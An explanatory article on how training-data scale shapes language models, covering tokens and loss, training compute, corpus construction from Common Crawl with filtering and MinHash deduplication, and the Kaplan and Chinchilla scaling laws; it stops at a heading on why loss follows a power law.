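# How the scale of training data shapes AI capabilities and risks

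## What training data is and how models learn from it

Training data is what a machine-learning system learns from. For large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, it is mostly text: web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code and, increasingly, the output of other models. Developers train such a model by having it predict text trillions of times and adjusting it after each batch of predictions to reduce its errors. The model learns grammar and facts through this process; developers do not write them in.

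The largest collections of training data grew from about a billion words in 2018 to tens of trillions by 2025. This growth raises questions about what more data, or better data, adds to a model's capabilities, and about what risks it brings. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need almost 700,000 years to read thirty trillion words, so no developer knows everything that a model has learned from. The data can include private details, dangerous instructions and pages that somebody planted on purpose.

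### Tokens, corpora and parameters

A language model computes with numbers, so developers first cut text into tokens, the units that the model reads and predicts. A token is usually a word or part of a word. Developers commonly build the list of possible tokens by starting with single characters, merging the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a sample of text into a new unit, and repeating until the list is long enough, often around 100,000 entries. Common words end up as single tokens, while a rare surname may take four or five. In English, three words come to roughly four tokens.

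The corpus is all the text that developers assemble to train a model. Its size is usually measured by counting each item in it once, however many times training repeats it. Our World in Data (2026) gives the example of a learner who studies 100 different photos of birds and has a training set of 100, even after going through them several times. For language models, the items counted are tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and training sets their values. Large models have billions or trillions of them. Given a stretch of text, the model combines the tokens with its parameters in a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

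### Pretraining and loss

Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses by far the most text. Greene (2026) describes the procedure in *Compression and Intelligence*. The parameters start at random values. The model takes a sequence from the corpus and, at each position, gives probabilities for the next token using only the tokens before it. A formula scores those probabilities against the actual next token. The training program then calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the score and adjusts them all slightly to improve it. A pass through the corpus produces a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions.

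The score is the loss, the average negative log probability that the model gave to the true next token. For a text of T tokens,

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(true token at position t, given the tokens before it)

Suppose a model gave the three tokens that actually came next probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which add up to 2.30. The loss is their average, about 0.77, and a lower loss is better. A model that gave every true token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, while one that spread its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens, much as an untrained model does, would have a loss of about 11.5. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply, since a true token with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the sum.

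Some papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Here it is about 2.15, so this model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Greene uses logarithms to base 2, which turn 0.77 into 1.11 bits per token. This is the least storage per token that a program using the model's predictions would need to compress the text and recover it exactly, so better predictions allow smaller files.

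Learning to predict text can teach a model other skills, because much of what people write is hard to predict without some grasp of its subject. The digits after an equals sign follow from the sum before it, and the next line of a program depends on what the earlier lines did, so parameters that capture arithmetic or program logic lower the loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of OpenAI, argues more broadly that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large corpus.

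A model can achieve a low loss on its training text by memorizing it, so developers measure loss on held-out text, which they keep out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), for example, describes how OpenAI tested 13 of its base models on a fixed sample of its own code. Comparing losses between companies is harder. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that different token lists and test texts give different scores. A model with longer tokens makes fewer predictions per page, but each one is harder.

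### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. A simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The model uses about two to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. Chinchilla, which the laboratory DeepMind built in 2022, had this many parameters and training tokens. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps records on AI models, lists its training at 5.8 × 10^23 operations.

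In this rule, "tokens" means tokens processed, including repeats, whereas the size of a corpus excludes repeats. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and a corpus of about 11 billion tokens, so a single pass would have taken about 10^20 operations. Epoch AI estimates 1.9 × 10^21, which corresponds to roughly twenty passes over the same text. The parameter count also needs care, because in many recent models only some of the parameters are used for any given token. The Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion at a time. Its 36 trillion tokens at 22 billion parameters come to 4.8 × 10^24 operations, which is Epoch AI's figure. Using all 235 billion would give a result more than ten times too high.

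The compute needed for training depends on the model's size multiplied by the amount of text it is trained on, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must train a bigger model on less text. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, to find the best balance between the two.

### Post-training and reinforcement learning

A base model that receives a question may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training makes the model useful. Developers usually start by training it on example conversations, where it learns to predict good answers written by people or other models, just as it learned to predict web pages.

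In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, often many times, and receives a score for each attempt. The score may come from a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem, a set of software tests, or a second model that has learned which answers people prefer. The training program then adjusts the parameters so that the choices in high-scoring attempts become more likely. The developer supplies the tasks and scores, while the model produces the text it learns from. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, says this stage teaches models, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

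Reinforcement learning has become a large part of training. Microsoft AI (2026) designed its reinforcement learning for the model MAI-Thinking-1 so that performance would keep improving over many thousands of steps, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. So the size of a corpus and the loss of a base model don't fully determine what the finished model can do. Kaplan claims only that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining.

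### How researchers came to believe in scale

For most of the 1990s, language-processing researchers competed to design better learning methods and tested them on small collections of text. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, noted that the standard corpora still held a million words or fewer, although hundreds of billions of words were by then online. The two Microsoft researchers chose a modest task, picking the right word from a set that writers often confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principal" and "principle". Any well-edited text already contains the right answers for this task, so nobody has to label it.

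Banko and Brill give the detailed results in a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*. They collected a billion words of news, literature, scientific abstracts and government transcripts, trained five learning methods on growing portions of it, and tested them on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the corpus grew tenfold, and it was still rising at a billion words. The worst method trained on about 20 million words beat the best method trained on one million. A very simple method, which just counted the words on either side of the gap, was among the best at a million words but came last at a billion.

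Banko and Brill also examined the errors that remained. In a sample of the errors one method made after training on a billion words, 57% involved an informative word that had never appeared in the training text, which more data could fix. Another 42% came from sentences where the nearby words were not enough to determine the answer. They concluded that more data would not help with these unless the method also used more of the context. Because they had tested only one narrow task, they could not show that the same would hold for language in general, and they proposed studying that next.

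Eight years later, three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, made the general case in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They compared the Brown Corpus, a carefully annotated collection of a million English words, with a collection a million times larger that Google had released in 2006. Google's was full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences, but they thought its size outweighed these flaws. In their view, speech recognition and machine translation had succeeded because people transcribe and translate every day, which produces examples that models can learn from. They also described a program that filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs. It did badly with thousands of pictures to draw on and quite well with millions.

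The article was an essay with no new experiment, and only part of its advice has lasted. It recommended keeping the data more or less whole, in huge tables of phrases and their frequencies, rather than summarising it in a fixed set of parameters. Today's language models do summarise their data in this way. But the article's advice to learn from plentiful unlabelled text describes pretraining well.

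The turning point in computer vision was ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues had people label by hand. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the yearly ImageNet contest by a wide margin, and many researchers concluded that neural networks, an old idea, had lacked data and computing power. Labelling on that scale was expensive. Like Banko and Brill's task, next-token prediction avoids this cost by taking the right answers from the text itself, but it uses every word as an answer. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the text of web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. The model could then make a passable attempt at summarising a passage or answering a question, although nobody had trained it for either.

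### From billions of tokens to tens of trillions

Epoch AI's records show how training datasets grew after that. The sizes below are approximate, partly because some are counted in words and others in tokens, but that difference is small compared with the growth.

| Model | Developer | Date | Size of training dataset | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 1 billion | 1.8 × 10^19 |
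| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 11 billion | 1.9 × 10^21 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 370 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 5.8 × 10^23 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 4.9 trillion | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | 16 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |

Training on more data does not always take more compute. Qwen3 was trained on more than twice as much text as Llama 3.1 with about an eighth of the compute, because it uses only a small fraction of its parameters to process each token.

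Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year. The growth from GPT-2 to Qwen3 fits that rate almost exactly, but much of it came early, and the average from GPT-3 to Qwen3 is nearer a factor of 2.5 a year. Epoch AI's figure of 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would change this pattern, but it looks like an outlier because it is more than six times the figure for the smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day. Growth at either rate would soon be limited by the supply of text, since Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, holds only hundreds of trillions of words before filtering.

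The newest models in that list date from August 2025, and it is hard to establish what has happened since. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, also reports that leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, in runs of more than 100 days. But it says the recent data is incomplete because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes for several of their most resource-intensive models. The published growth rate is therefore increasingly based on companies that still report their figures, many of them Chinese, and may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

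## How web pages become a training corpus

Most companies that train large models keep their data methods secret, so the best accounts of how to build a corpus come from open projects. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of almost every decision behind FineWeb, a corpus from Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces DCLM, a contest in which researchers filter the same pool of web text and train the same model on the results. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step how the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI built Dolma 3, the corpus for its Olmo 3 models. All three projects take web pages from the public archive Common Crawl and discard most of them. Dolma 3 started from 252.6 billion web documents, and about one in eighty ended up in the training data.

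### Crawling and storage

Common Crawl, a nonprofit that began in 2007, offers more than 300 billion pages free of charge. Its crawler downloads pages and adds the links in them to a list of pages to fetch. The list is always longer than the crawler can get through. Common Crawl therefore limits how many pages it takes from each host and favours sites that the rest of the web can reach in few links (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, 2026).

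According to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, that month's crawl took two weeks and collected 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts, totaling 382 tebibytes uncompressed (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes). About 768 million of the addresses were new, and earlier crawls had visited the other two thirds. The November 2025 crawl reached 45.2 million hosts (Common Crawl, *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2025).

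To estimate what the crawler misses, Paris and colleagues compared which domains turned up in 51 crawls between 2020 and 2025. The overlaps fitted a model in which about 40% of domains appear in every crawl and the rest appear only in some. They estimated that each crawl covers about 78% of the domains that the crawler's rules admit. Those domains make up much less than the whole web, and the crawler may fetch only a few pages from a domain it covers.

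Common Crawl also cuts off files at 5 mebibytes. Before March 2025 the limit was 1 mebibyte, so the older archives lack the ends of some long documents. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away, but some publishers complain that Common Crawl collects too much. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* summarises an investigation by *The Atlantic*, which found that the archive contains millions of news articles that readers normally have to pay for.

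For each page, Common Crawl saves the server's full reply, including the HTML code, in a format called WARC. The November 2026 crawl fills 100,000 WARC files, which take up 88 tebibytes after compression. Common Crawl also provides a plain-text version, which takes up only 6 tebibytes. An index gives the file, position and length of every page, so a project can download just the pages it wants. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which presents a Turkish language model, used this method to fetch only Turkish pages. Small format changes can break software that reads the archive. In April 2026, Common Crawl corrected a label on its records of revisited pages (*April 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026), and a program that looks only for the old label could skip those records.

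### Extracting the text

The HTML code of a page mixes the main text with menus, advertisements, cookie notices and scripts, and an extraction program has to try to separate them. Common Crawl's plain-text version keeps too much of the unwanted material. Penedo and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on that version and on text extracted from the WARC files with a program called trafilatura, and the trafilatura text gave clearly better results. Li and colleagues measured a gain of at least 2.5 points in the average score on 22 tests, on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100. Another extractor, resiliparse, did about as well and ran eight times as fast, which matters with 200 billion documents. Many earlier open corpora used the plain-text version, and Li and colleagues think this may partly explain why those corpora produced weaker models.

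Extraction can also lose information needed later. Resiliparse does not reliably keep a page's publication date, so the pipeline in *CORTEX* (2026) also runs trafilatura. Mathematical notation is easily lost too, so Ettinger and colleagues added web pages that another project had reprocessed to preserve it. They also collected 238 million academic PDFs and converted them with the program olmOCR. The 108 million that remained after filtering supplied 13.6% of the tokens in the training mix.

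### Detecting the language and applying rules

Next, a small classifier estimates which language each document is in. Penedo and colleagues kept a page if its score for English was at least 0.65, while the English corpus *CuraWeb* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold keeps out more text in other languages but also removes some English pages, especially short ones and ones that mix languages. Multilingual corpora tend to group regional variants of a language together, which is one reason *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) presents a separate corpus for European Portuguese.

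Simple rules then remove pages from known spam and adult sites, and pages that are very short, full of symbols or highly repetitive. Together with the language check, these rules cut Dolma 3 from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. They can have side effects. For example, one of FineWeb's rules drops any page with a curly bracket, which is rare in prose but common in code. Penedo and colleagues warn that FineWeb probably contains little code because of its filters. Many pipelines also use classifiers to score pages for quality.

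### Finding duplicates

Web crawls contain many copies of the same text, because news sites reprint agency reports and crawlers return to the same pages month after month. To remove exact copies, a program computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each document and keeps one document per fingerprint. This step cut Dolma 3 from 38.8 billion documents to 12.8 billion, and CuraWeb from 184.9 billion to 41.4 billion.

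Two copies of a page have different fingerprints if their dates or footers differ. Comparing every pair of documents would take far too long, since 10 billion documents make about 5 × 10^19 pairs. Most large projects instead use MinHash, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder described in 1997.

FineWeb's version of MinHash treats a document as the set of all its runs of five consecutive words. The similarity of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. Changing three widely spaced words in a 104-word text alters 15 of its 100 runs, so the two versions share 85 of 115 distinct runs and have a similarity of 0.74.

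A hash function turns each run into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. The program hashes every run in a document and keeps only the smallest number. Each distinct run in a pair of documents is equally likely to have the smallest number across both. The two documents have the same minimum only if the run with that number occurs in both, so the chance of a match is s, the fraction of their distinct runs that they share.

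FineWeb's pipeline repeats this with 112 hash functions, which reduces a document of any length to 112 numbers, and divides them into 14 bands of 8. It treats two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers match in at least one band. The chance of this for a given band is s^8. The chance that a band fails to match is therefore 1 − s^8, and the chance that all 14 fail is (1 − s^8)^14. This gives

chance of catching the pair = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

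The chance that two documents match in at least one band is about 5% for a similarity of 0.5, 56% for 0.7, 77% for 0.75 and 99% for 0.85. The program can find these matches without comparing every pair by sorting the documents by the contents of each band.

More hashes give a sharper cut-off. RefinedWeb, an earlier open corpus, used 450 bands of 20 hashes. This lowers the chance of catching a pair with a similarity of 0.7 to 30%, and raises the chance for a pair at 0.8 from 92% to more than 99%. But it takes 80 times as many hashes, and Penedo and colleagues thought using fewer was worth the extra errors near the threshold.

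Chains of matches cause other errors. If document A matches B and B matches C, FineWeb's pipeline puts all three in one cluster and keeps one at random, even if A and C have less in common. To guard against this, Ettinger and colleagues checked how similar the pairs within each cluster actually were. They kept the most recent copy, which left 9.8 billion documents. They then cut repeats of passages of at least 500 bytes, such as headers and footers, which removed another 14% of the text.

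Li and colleagues also tried a Bloom filter, a compact record of passages already seen that can occasionally flag a new passage as a repeat. Models trained on text deduplicated this way scored within 0.2 points of those trained on text deduplicated with MinHash, and the Bloom filter was easier to use on more than 10 terabytes of text.

### How much to deduplicate

Early evidence suggested removing as many duplicates as possible. Katherine Lee and colleagues argued for this in their 2021 paper *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. *Fine PT-PT Web* cites their work as evidence that deduplication consistently improves models and reduces memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce passages of its training data word for word.

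Penedo and colleagues expected similar gains from deduplicating 96 crawls against one another, but the resulting model was hardly better than one trained on text with no deduplication. They worked from the newest crawl to the oldest, removing from each whatever a newer one already contained. This removed up to 90% of the oldest crawls and reduced the corpus from about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. They trained the model on 350 billion of the remaining tokens.

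To find out why, they trained two models on text from a 2013 crawl. The first used the 31 billion tokens that had survived deduplication across crawls. The second used 171 billion tokens from the text that had been removed, after deduplicating that text only against itself. The second model did better. The surviving text had more advertisements, lists of keywords and bad formatting. A likely explanation is that good pages stay online for years and appear in many crawls, so deduplication removed them from the older crawls and left the junk. Ettinger and colleagues cite later research in which documents with more copies tended to be of higher quality.

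Penedo and colleagues then deduplicated each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens. A model trained on a sample of these tokens performed as well as one trained on RefinedWeb. The researchers suggest that most of the benefit comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that also removing duplicates from small clusters can do harm.

Their experiment is good evidence that deduplicating each crawl separately gives a better mixture of pages, but it provides little evidence about how much repetition is safe in a full-size run, a problem they discuss. The sample of 350 billion tokens was less than 2% of the corpus, so a page that occurred in all 96 crawls would appear in it fewer than twice on average. A model trained on the whole corpus would process that page 96 times.

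Newer projects have gone back to deduplicating everything together. Ettinger and colleagues did this, then deliberately repeated the best pages up to seven times so that the repetition would be concentrated in good text. Marin, an open project at the research organisation Open Athena, also deduplicates globally. Held (2026) reports in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* that this removed 2.13 trillion of Marin's 25.25 trillion tokens. Marin then removed documents that shared a run of 13 words with test material, which came to another 14 billion tokens.

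### Tokenising, shuffling and delivery

A tokeniser then splits the text into tokens and converts each one into a number. Corpus sizes are only roughly comparable because projects use different tokenisers. FineWeb counts its 15 trillion tokens with GPT-2's tokeniser, while Marin uses Llama 3's. A tokeniser based mainly on English splits other languages into more pieces, so the same number of tokens covers less text in those languages. A developer who changes the tokeniser has to tokenise the whole corpus again.

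Training on pages in the order they were crawled would give the model long stretches from one site or period, and adjusting to each stretch would make it worse at the rest. Developers therefore shuffle the documents. At four bytes a token, the 5.93 trillion tokens of Dolma 3's training mix take up about 24 terabytes, more than most computers can hold in memory. Developers can instead assign each document at random to one of thousands of files, called shards, and then shuffle each shard. They usually join the documents end to end and cut them into sequences of equal length, which was 2,048 tokens in FineWeb's tests. Some cuts fall in the middle of a document, so the model has to predict the second part without seeing the first.

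The sequences go to the model in batches. For the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters, a batch was about 8 million tokens. Split equally among 1,024 chips, that is about 8,000 tokens each. The main pretraining run covered 5.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 700,000 batches, in about 44.5 days. Together, the chips needed an average of 1.4 million tokens a second. At four bytes per token, that is less than 6 megabytes a second, which a good home internet connection could carry. It is harder to get the right piece of the right batch to every chip on time, because one late chip can hold up all the others.

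Long runs also crash, and the 44.5 days include restarts. The number of chips doubled from 512 to 1,024 after the first 9.5 days. To resume a run, developers load a checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters and other training settings. They also have to restore the loader's position in the data. If the loader restarted from the beginning, the model would repeat some text and miss other text, perhaps without any error message. One way to prevent this is to fix the data order in advance with a recorded random seed. The batch number then determines which tokens the batch contains, however many chips share the work.

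A fixed order also lets developers investigate problems afterwards. If the loss suddenly rises at batch 400,000, they can look up the text in that batch and may find, say, a file of garbled characters. They can then go back to an earlier checkpoint and train again without the batch. If the loss no longer rises, the batch probably contributed to the problem. It may not be the whole cause, since the same text might do no harm when the parameters are different.

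Outsiders can do some of this too if the developer publishes the data in the form the model received. Ettinger and colleagues released a reconstruction of all the tokens used in training. This is more precise than publishing the corpus alone, because the larger Olmo 3 model stopped at 5.5 trillion of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the mix and never trained on the remaining 7% or so.

### Costs and access

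The table compares how much text four of these corpora started with and how much they kept. Marin lost much less than the others because it started from 152 existing datasets, most of whose text came from a few open-source laboratories. FineWeb has since grown to 18.5 trillion tokens.

| Corpus | Starting material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 96 crawls, about 36 trillion tokens after the first filters | 15 trillion tokens |
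| DCLM-Baseline | 200 billion documents, 240 trillion tokens | 3.8 trillion tokens |
| Dolma 3, web pages only | 104 crawls, 252.6 billion documents | 9.7 billion documents, 8.1 trillion tokens |
| Marin | 152 datasets, 25.25 trillion tokens | about 23.1 trillion tokens |

Much of the cost of building a new corpus comes from testing different versions of it. Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 small models to compare versions of FineWeb, which took about 80,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Running a classifier over the finished corpus to pick out educational pages took another 6,000 hours. At the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, the tests cost about $160,000 and the classifier about $12,000. These figures leave out the ordinary processors that extracted and deduplicated the text. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model cost much more, about $2.75 million for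 56 days on 1,024 chips, excluding the research beforehand.

Smaller groups can therefore do useful work on data. The smallest test in the DCLM contest takes 26 hours on one H100 and costs about $50 at the same rate. Since April 2026, Common Crawl has kept part of its archive on Hugging Face as well as on Amazon's servers. *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets* explains how to search the index without downloading the pages. Some developers pay a specialist instead. DatologyAI, for example, prepared all the pretraining data for the models in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

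Free data is much less useful to a group without donated computing time to train a large model on it. Marin has a staff of ten. Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) describes the project's plan to train a model with 535 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens over about three months. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) acknowledges that the project could start this run because a foundation donated the computing time.

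Common Crawl gives everyone the same raw web pages to start from, and it supplied about 60% of GPT-3's training data, according to *There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026). Open models and some larger developers still depend on it. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), from one of those developers, was trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, including Common Crawl pages collected up to October 2025. But Hall observes that the largest companies seem to have switched to their own crawlers, which lets them choose which sites to visit and how often.

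Some users also worry about depending on one archive. Masanès (2026), in *Europe’s AI runs on web data it does not control*, reports that 24 organisations have asked public authorities to treat the crawling, storage and indexing of the web as European public infrastructure. Europe is spending tens of billions of euros of public money on computing power and other things, but the organisations say it neither funds nor governs the web data that public AI relies on.

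## How loss falls as data grows

Collecting text and training on it are expensive, so developers want to know beforehand how much more text will help. Scaling laws let them estimate this. Researchers train many small models, record the loss of each, and fit a formula that relates loss to parameters and training tokens. They then use the formula to predict the loss of models that are too expensive to train more than once. The two best-known sets of laws came from OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022, and they lead to different conclusions about how to divide extra compute between a bigger model and more text.

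### The Kaplan laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They varied the number of parameters from 768 to 1.5 billion and the dataset from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also tried deep, narrow models and shallow, wide ones, but for a given number of parameters the shape changed the loss by only a few percent. With a model large enough that only the data held it back, the loss followed

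loss = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

where D is the number of tokens in the dataset. This is a power law, which means that each doubling of D multiplies the loss by the same factor, here 0.94. Going from 1 billion tokens to 2 billion lowers the loss by about 6%, and so does going from 10 billion to 20 billion, which takes ten times as much new text. Parameters followed a similar law, with a 5% reduction for each doubling.

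Larger models also needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with a fixed amount of compute should train a very large model and stop long before its loss levels off. By their estimate, the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the best number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as many tokens.

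Developers built bigger models without using much more text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, used 270 billion tokens.

### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

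- They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and looked up which run had the lowest loss at each amount of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. The smallest models did badly because they had too few parameters, and the largest because they had processed too little text. The best size was in between.
- They fitted a formula for the loss to the results of all the runs.

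In the three estimates, the best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate, each by a factor of about 3.2 when compute grows tenfold. For the model sizes then in use, this meant roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

To test the result, the DeepMind team trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. The team had also changed the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and stored the parameters more precisely. Those changes lowered the loss in a smaller model, so the different balance of parameters and tokens may not explain Chinchilla's whole gain. In a cleaner test, the team trained two models with 10^21 operations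 each. One had about 4.7 billion parameters, the best size according to Kaplan's law, and the other had 2.8 billion, the best size according to the new estimates. The smaller of these two ended with the lower loss.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually until the end of a run. Kaplan's team had planned its runs for about 130 billion tokens and used losses measured partway through, when the learning rate was still high. Those losses were higher than they would have been in runs planned to end at that point.

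Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found that this explained little of the gap. They started with settings close to Kaplan's and corrected them one after another, using models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. The starting point below is close to the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan's team first obtained, before they adjusted it to 0.73 to allow for batch size.

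| Settings, each row adding to the one above | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.84 |
| Compute in the model's last layer included | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.60 |
| Learning rate lowered to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Optimiser tuned for each model size, learning rate no longer lowered | 0.50 |

The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and it accounts for most of the computation in a very small model. Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. In Kaplan's runs it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which for some small models was as long as the best complete run.

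Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the difference to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out the embeddings, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This table can hold more than half of a small model's parameters, but its share shrinks as the model grows, so a count without it rises proportionally faster than the model's real size. When Pearce and Song counted this way for small models in Chinchilla's formula, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 with the embeddings counted and 0.74 without. The two papers differ on how much each cause contributed, but both support Chinchilla's nearly equal split.

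### A formula for the loss

The formula that Hoffmann's team fitted to its runs is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since even a perfect predictor cannot know exactly what somebody will write next. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and a finite amount of text.

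For a model with 70 billion parameters, the parameter term is about 0.083. With 1.4 trillion tokens, the data term is 0.163 and the total loss is 1.94. With 14 trillion tokens, the data term falls to 0.086 and the loss to 1.86. Each tenfold increase in text removes a little under half of the data term, so increasing to 140 trillion tokens would lower the loss by only another 0.04. These figures are long extrapolations, since no run behind the formula used more than about 500 billion tokens.

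In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and two other Epoch AI researchers checked the constants. They reconstructed the results of 240 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of Hoffmann's charts, then fitted the constants themselves and got different values.

| | Published constants | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
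| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2,085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Data term at 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Data term at 14 trillion tokens | 0.086 | 0.032 |
| Total loss of the 70-billion-parameter model | 1.94, falling to 1.86 | 1.97, falling to 1.93 |

With the new constants, ten times as much text lowers the loss by 0.043 instead of 0.078. Rounding explains a small part of the difference: the original estimate of β was 0.2849, and with that value the data term falls from 0.142 to 0.074. The larger problem was that the fitting program had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed. This also explains the team's narrow margins of error, which Besiroglu and colleagues calculated would have required about 600,000 training runs.

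The correction strengthens the case for 20 tokens per parameter. With compute fixed, training on 1% more tokens means having about 1% fewer parameters, which shrinks the data term by about β percent and grows the parameter term by about α percent. At the best split these changes cancel, so α times the parameter term equals β times the data term. For Chinchilla, which was trained at 20 tokens per parameter, the published constants give 0.028 for the first product and 0.046 for the second, which implies that the model should have been smaller and trained on more text. Those constants suggest a ratio of about 70, which conflicts with the team's other two methods. The corrected constants give 0.028 for both products.

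The new constants are uncertain too. The standard error of B is 1,293, and the colours in the chart show each loss only to within about 0.01. The formula may also be too simple, because it assumes that extra text lowers the loss equally for models of every size. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *Skaling*, found that extra text helps larger models more, and allowed for this by raising the sum of the parameter and data terms to a fitted power. For runs with more parameters and tokens than any used in the fit, this change cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% in their own experiments, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% in another group's.

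Even a 2% error in a loss of about 2 is 0.04, roughly the whole gain the corrected formula gives for ten times as much text. The best number of tokens per parameter is also uncertain. At the compute used for the largest models, Videau and colleagues get a ratio that differs from the older formula's by a factor of about 100.

### Why loss might follow a power law

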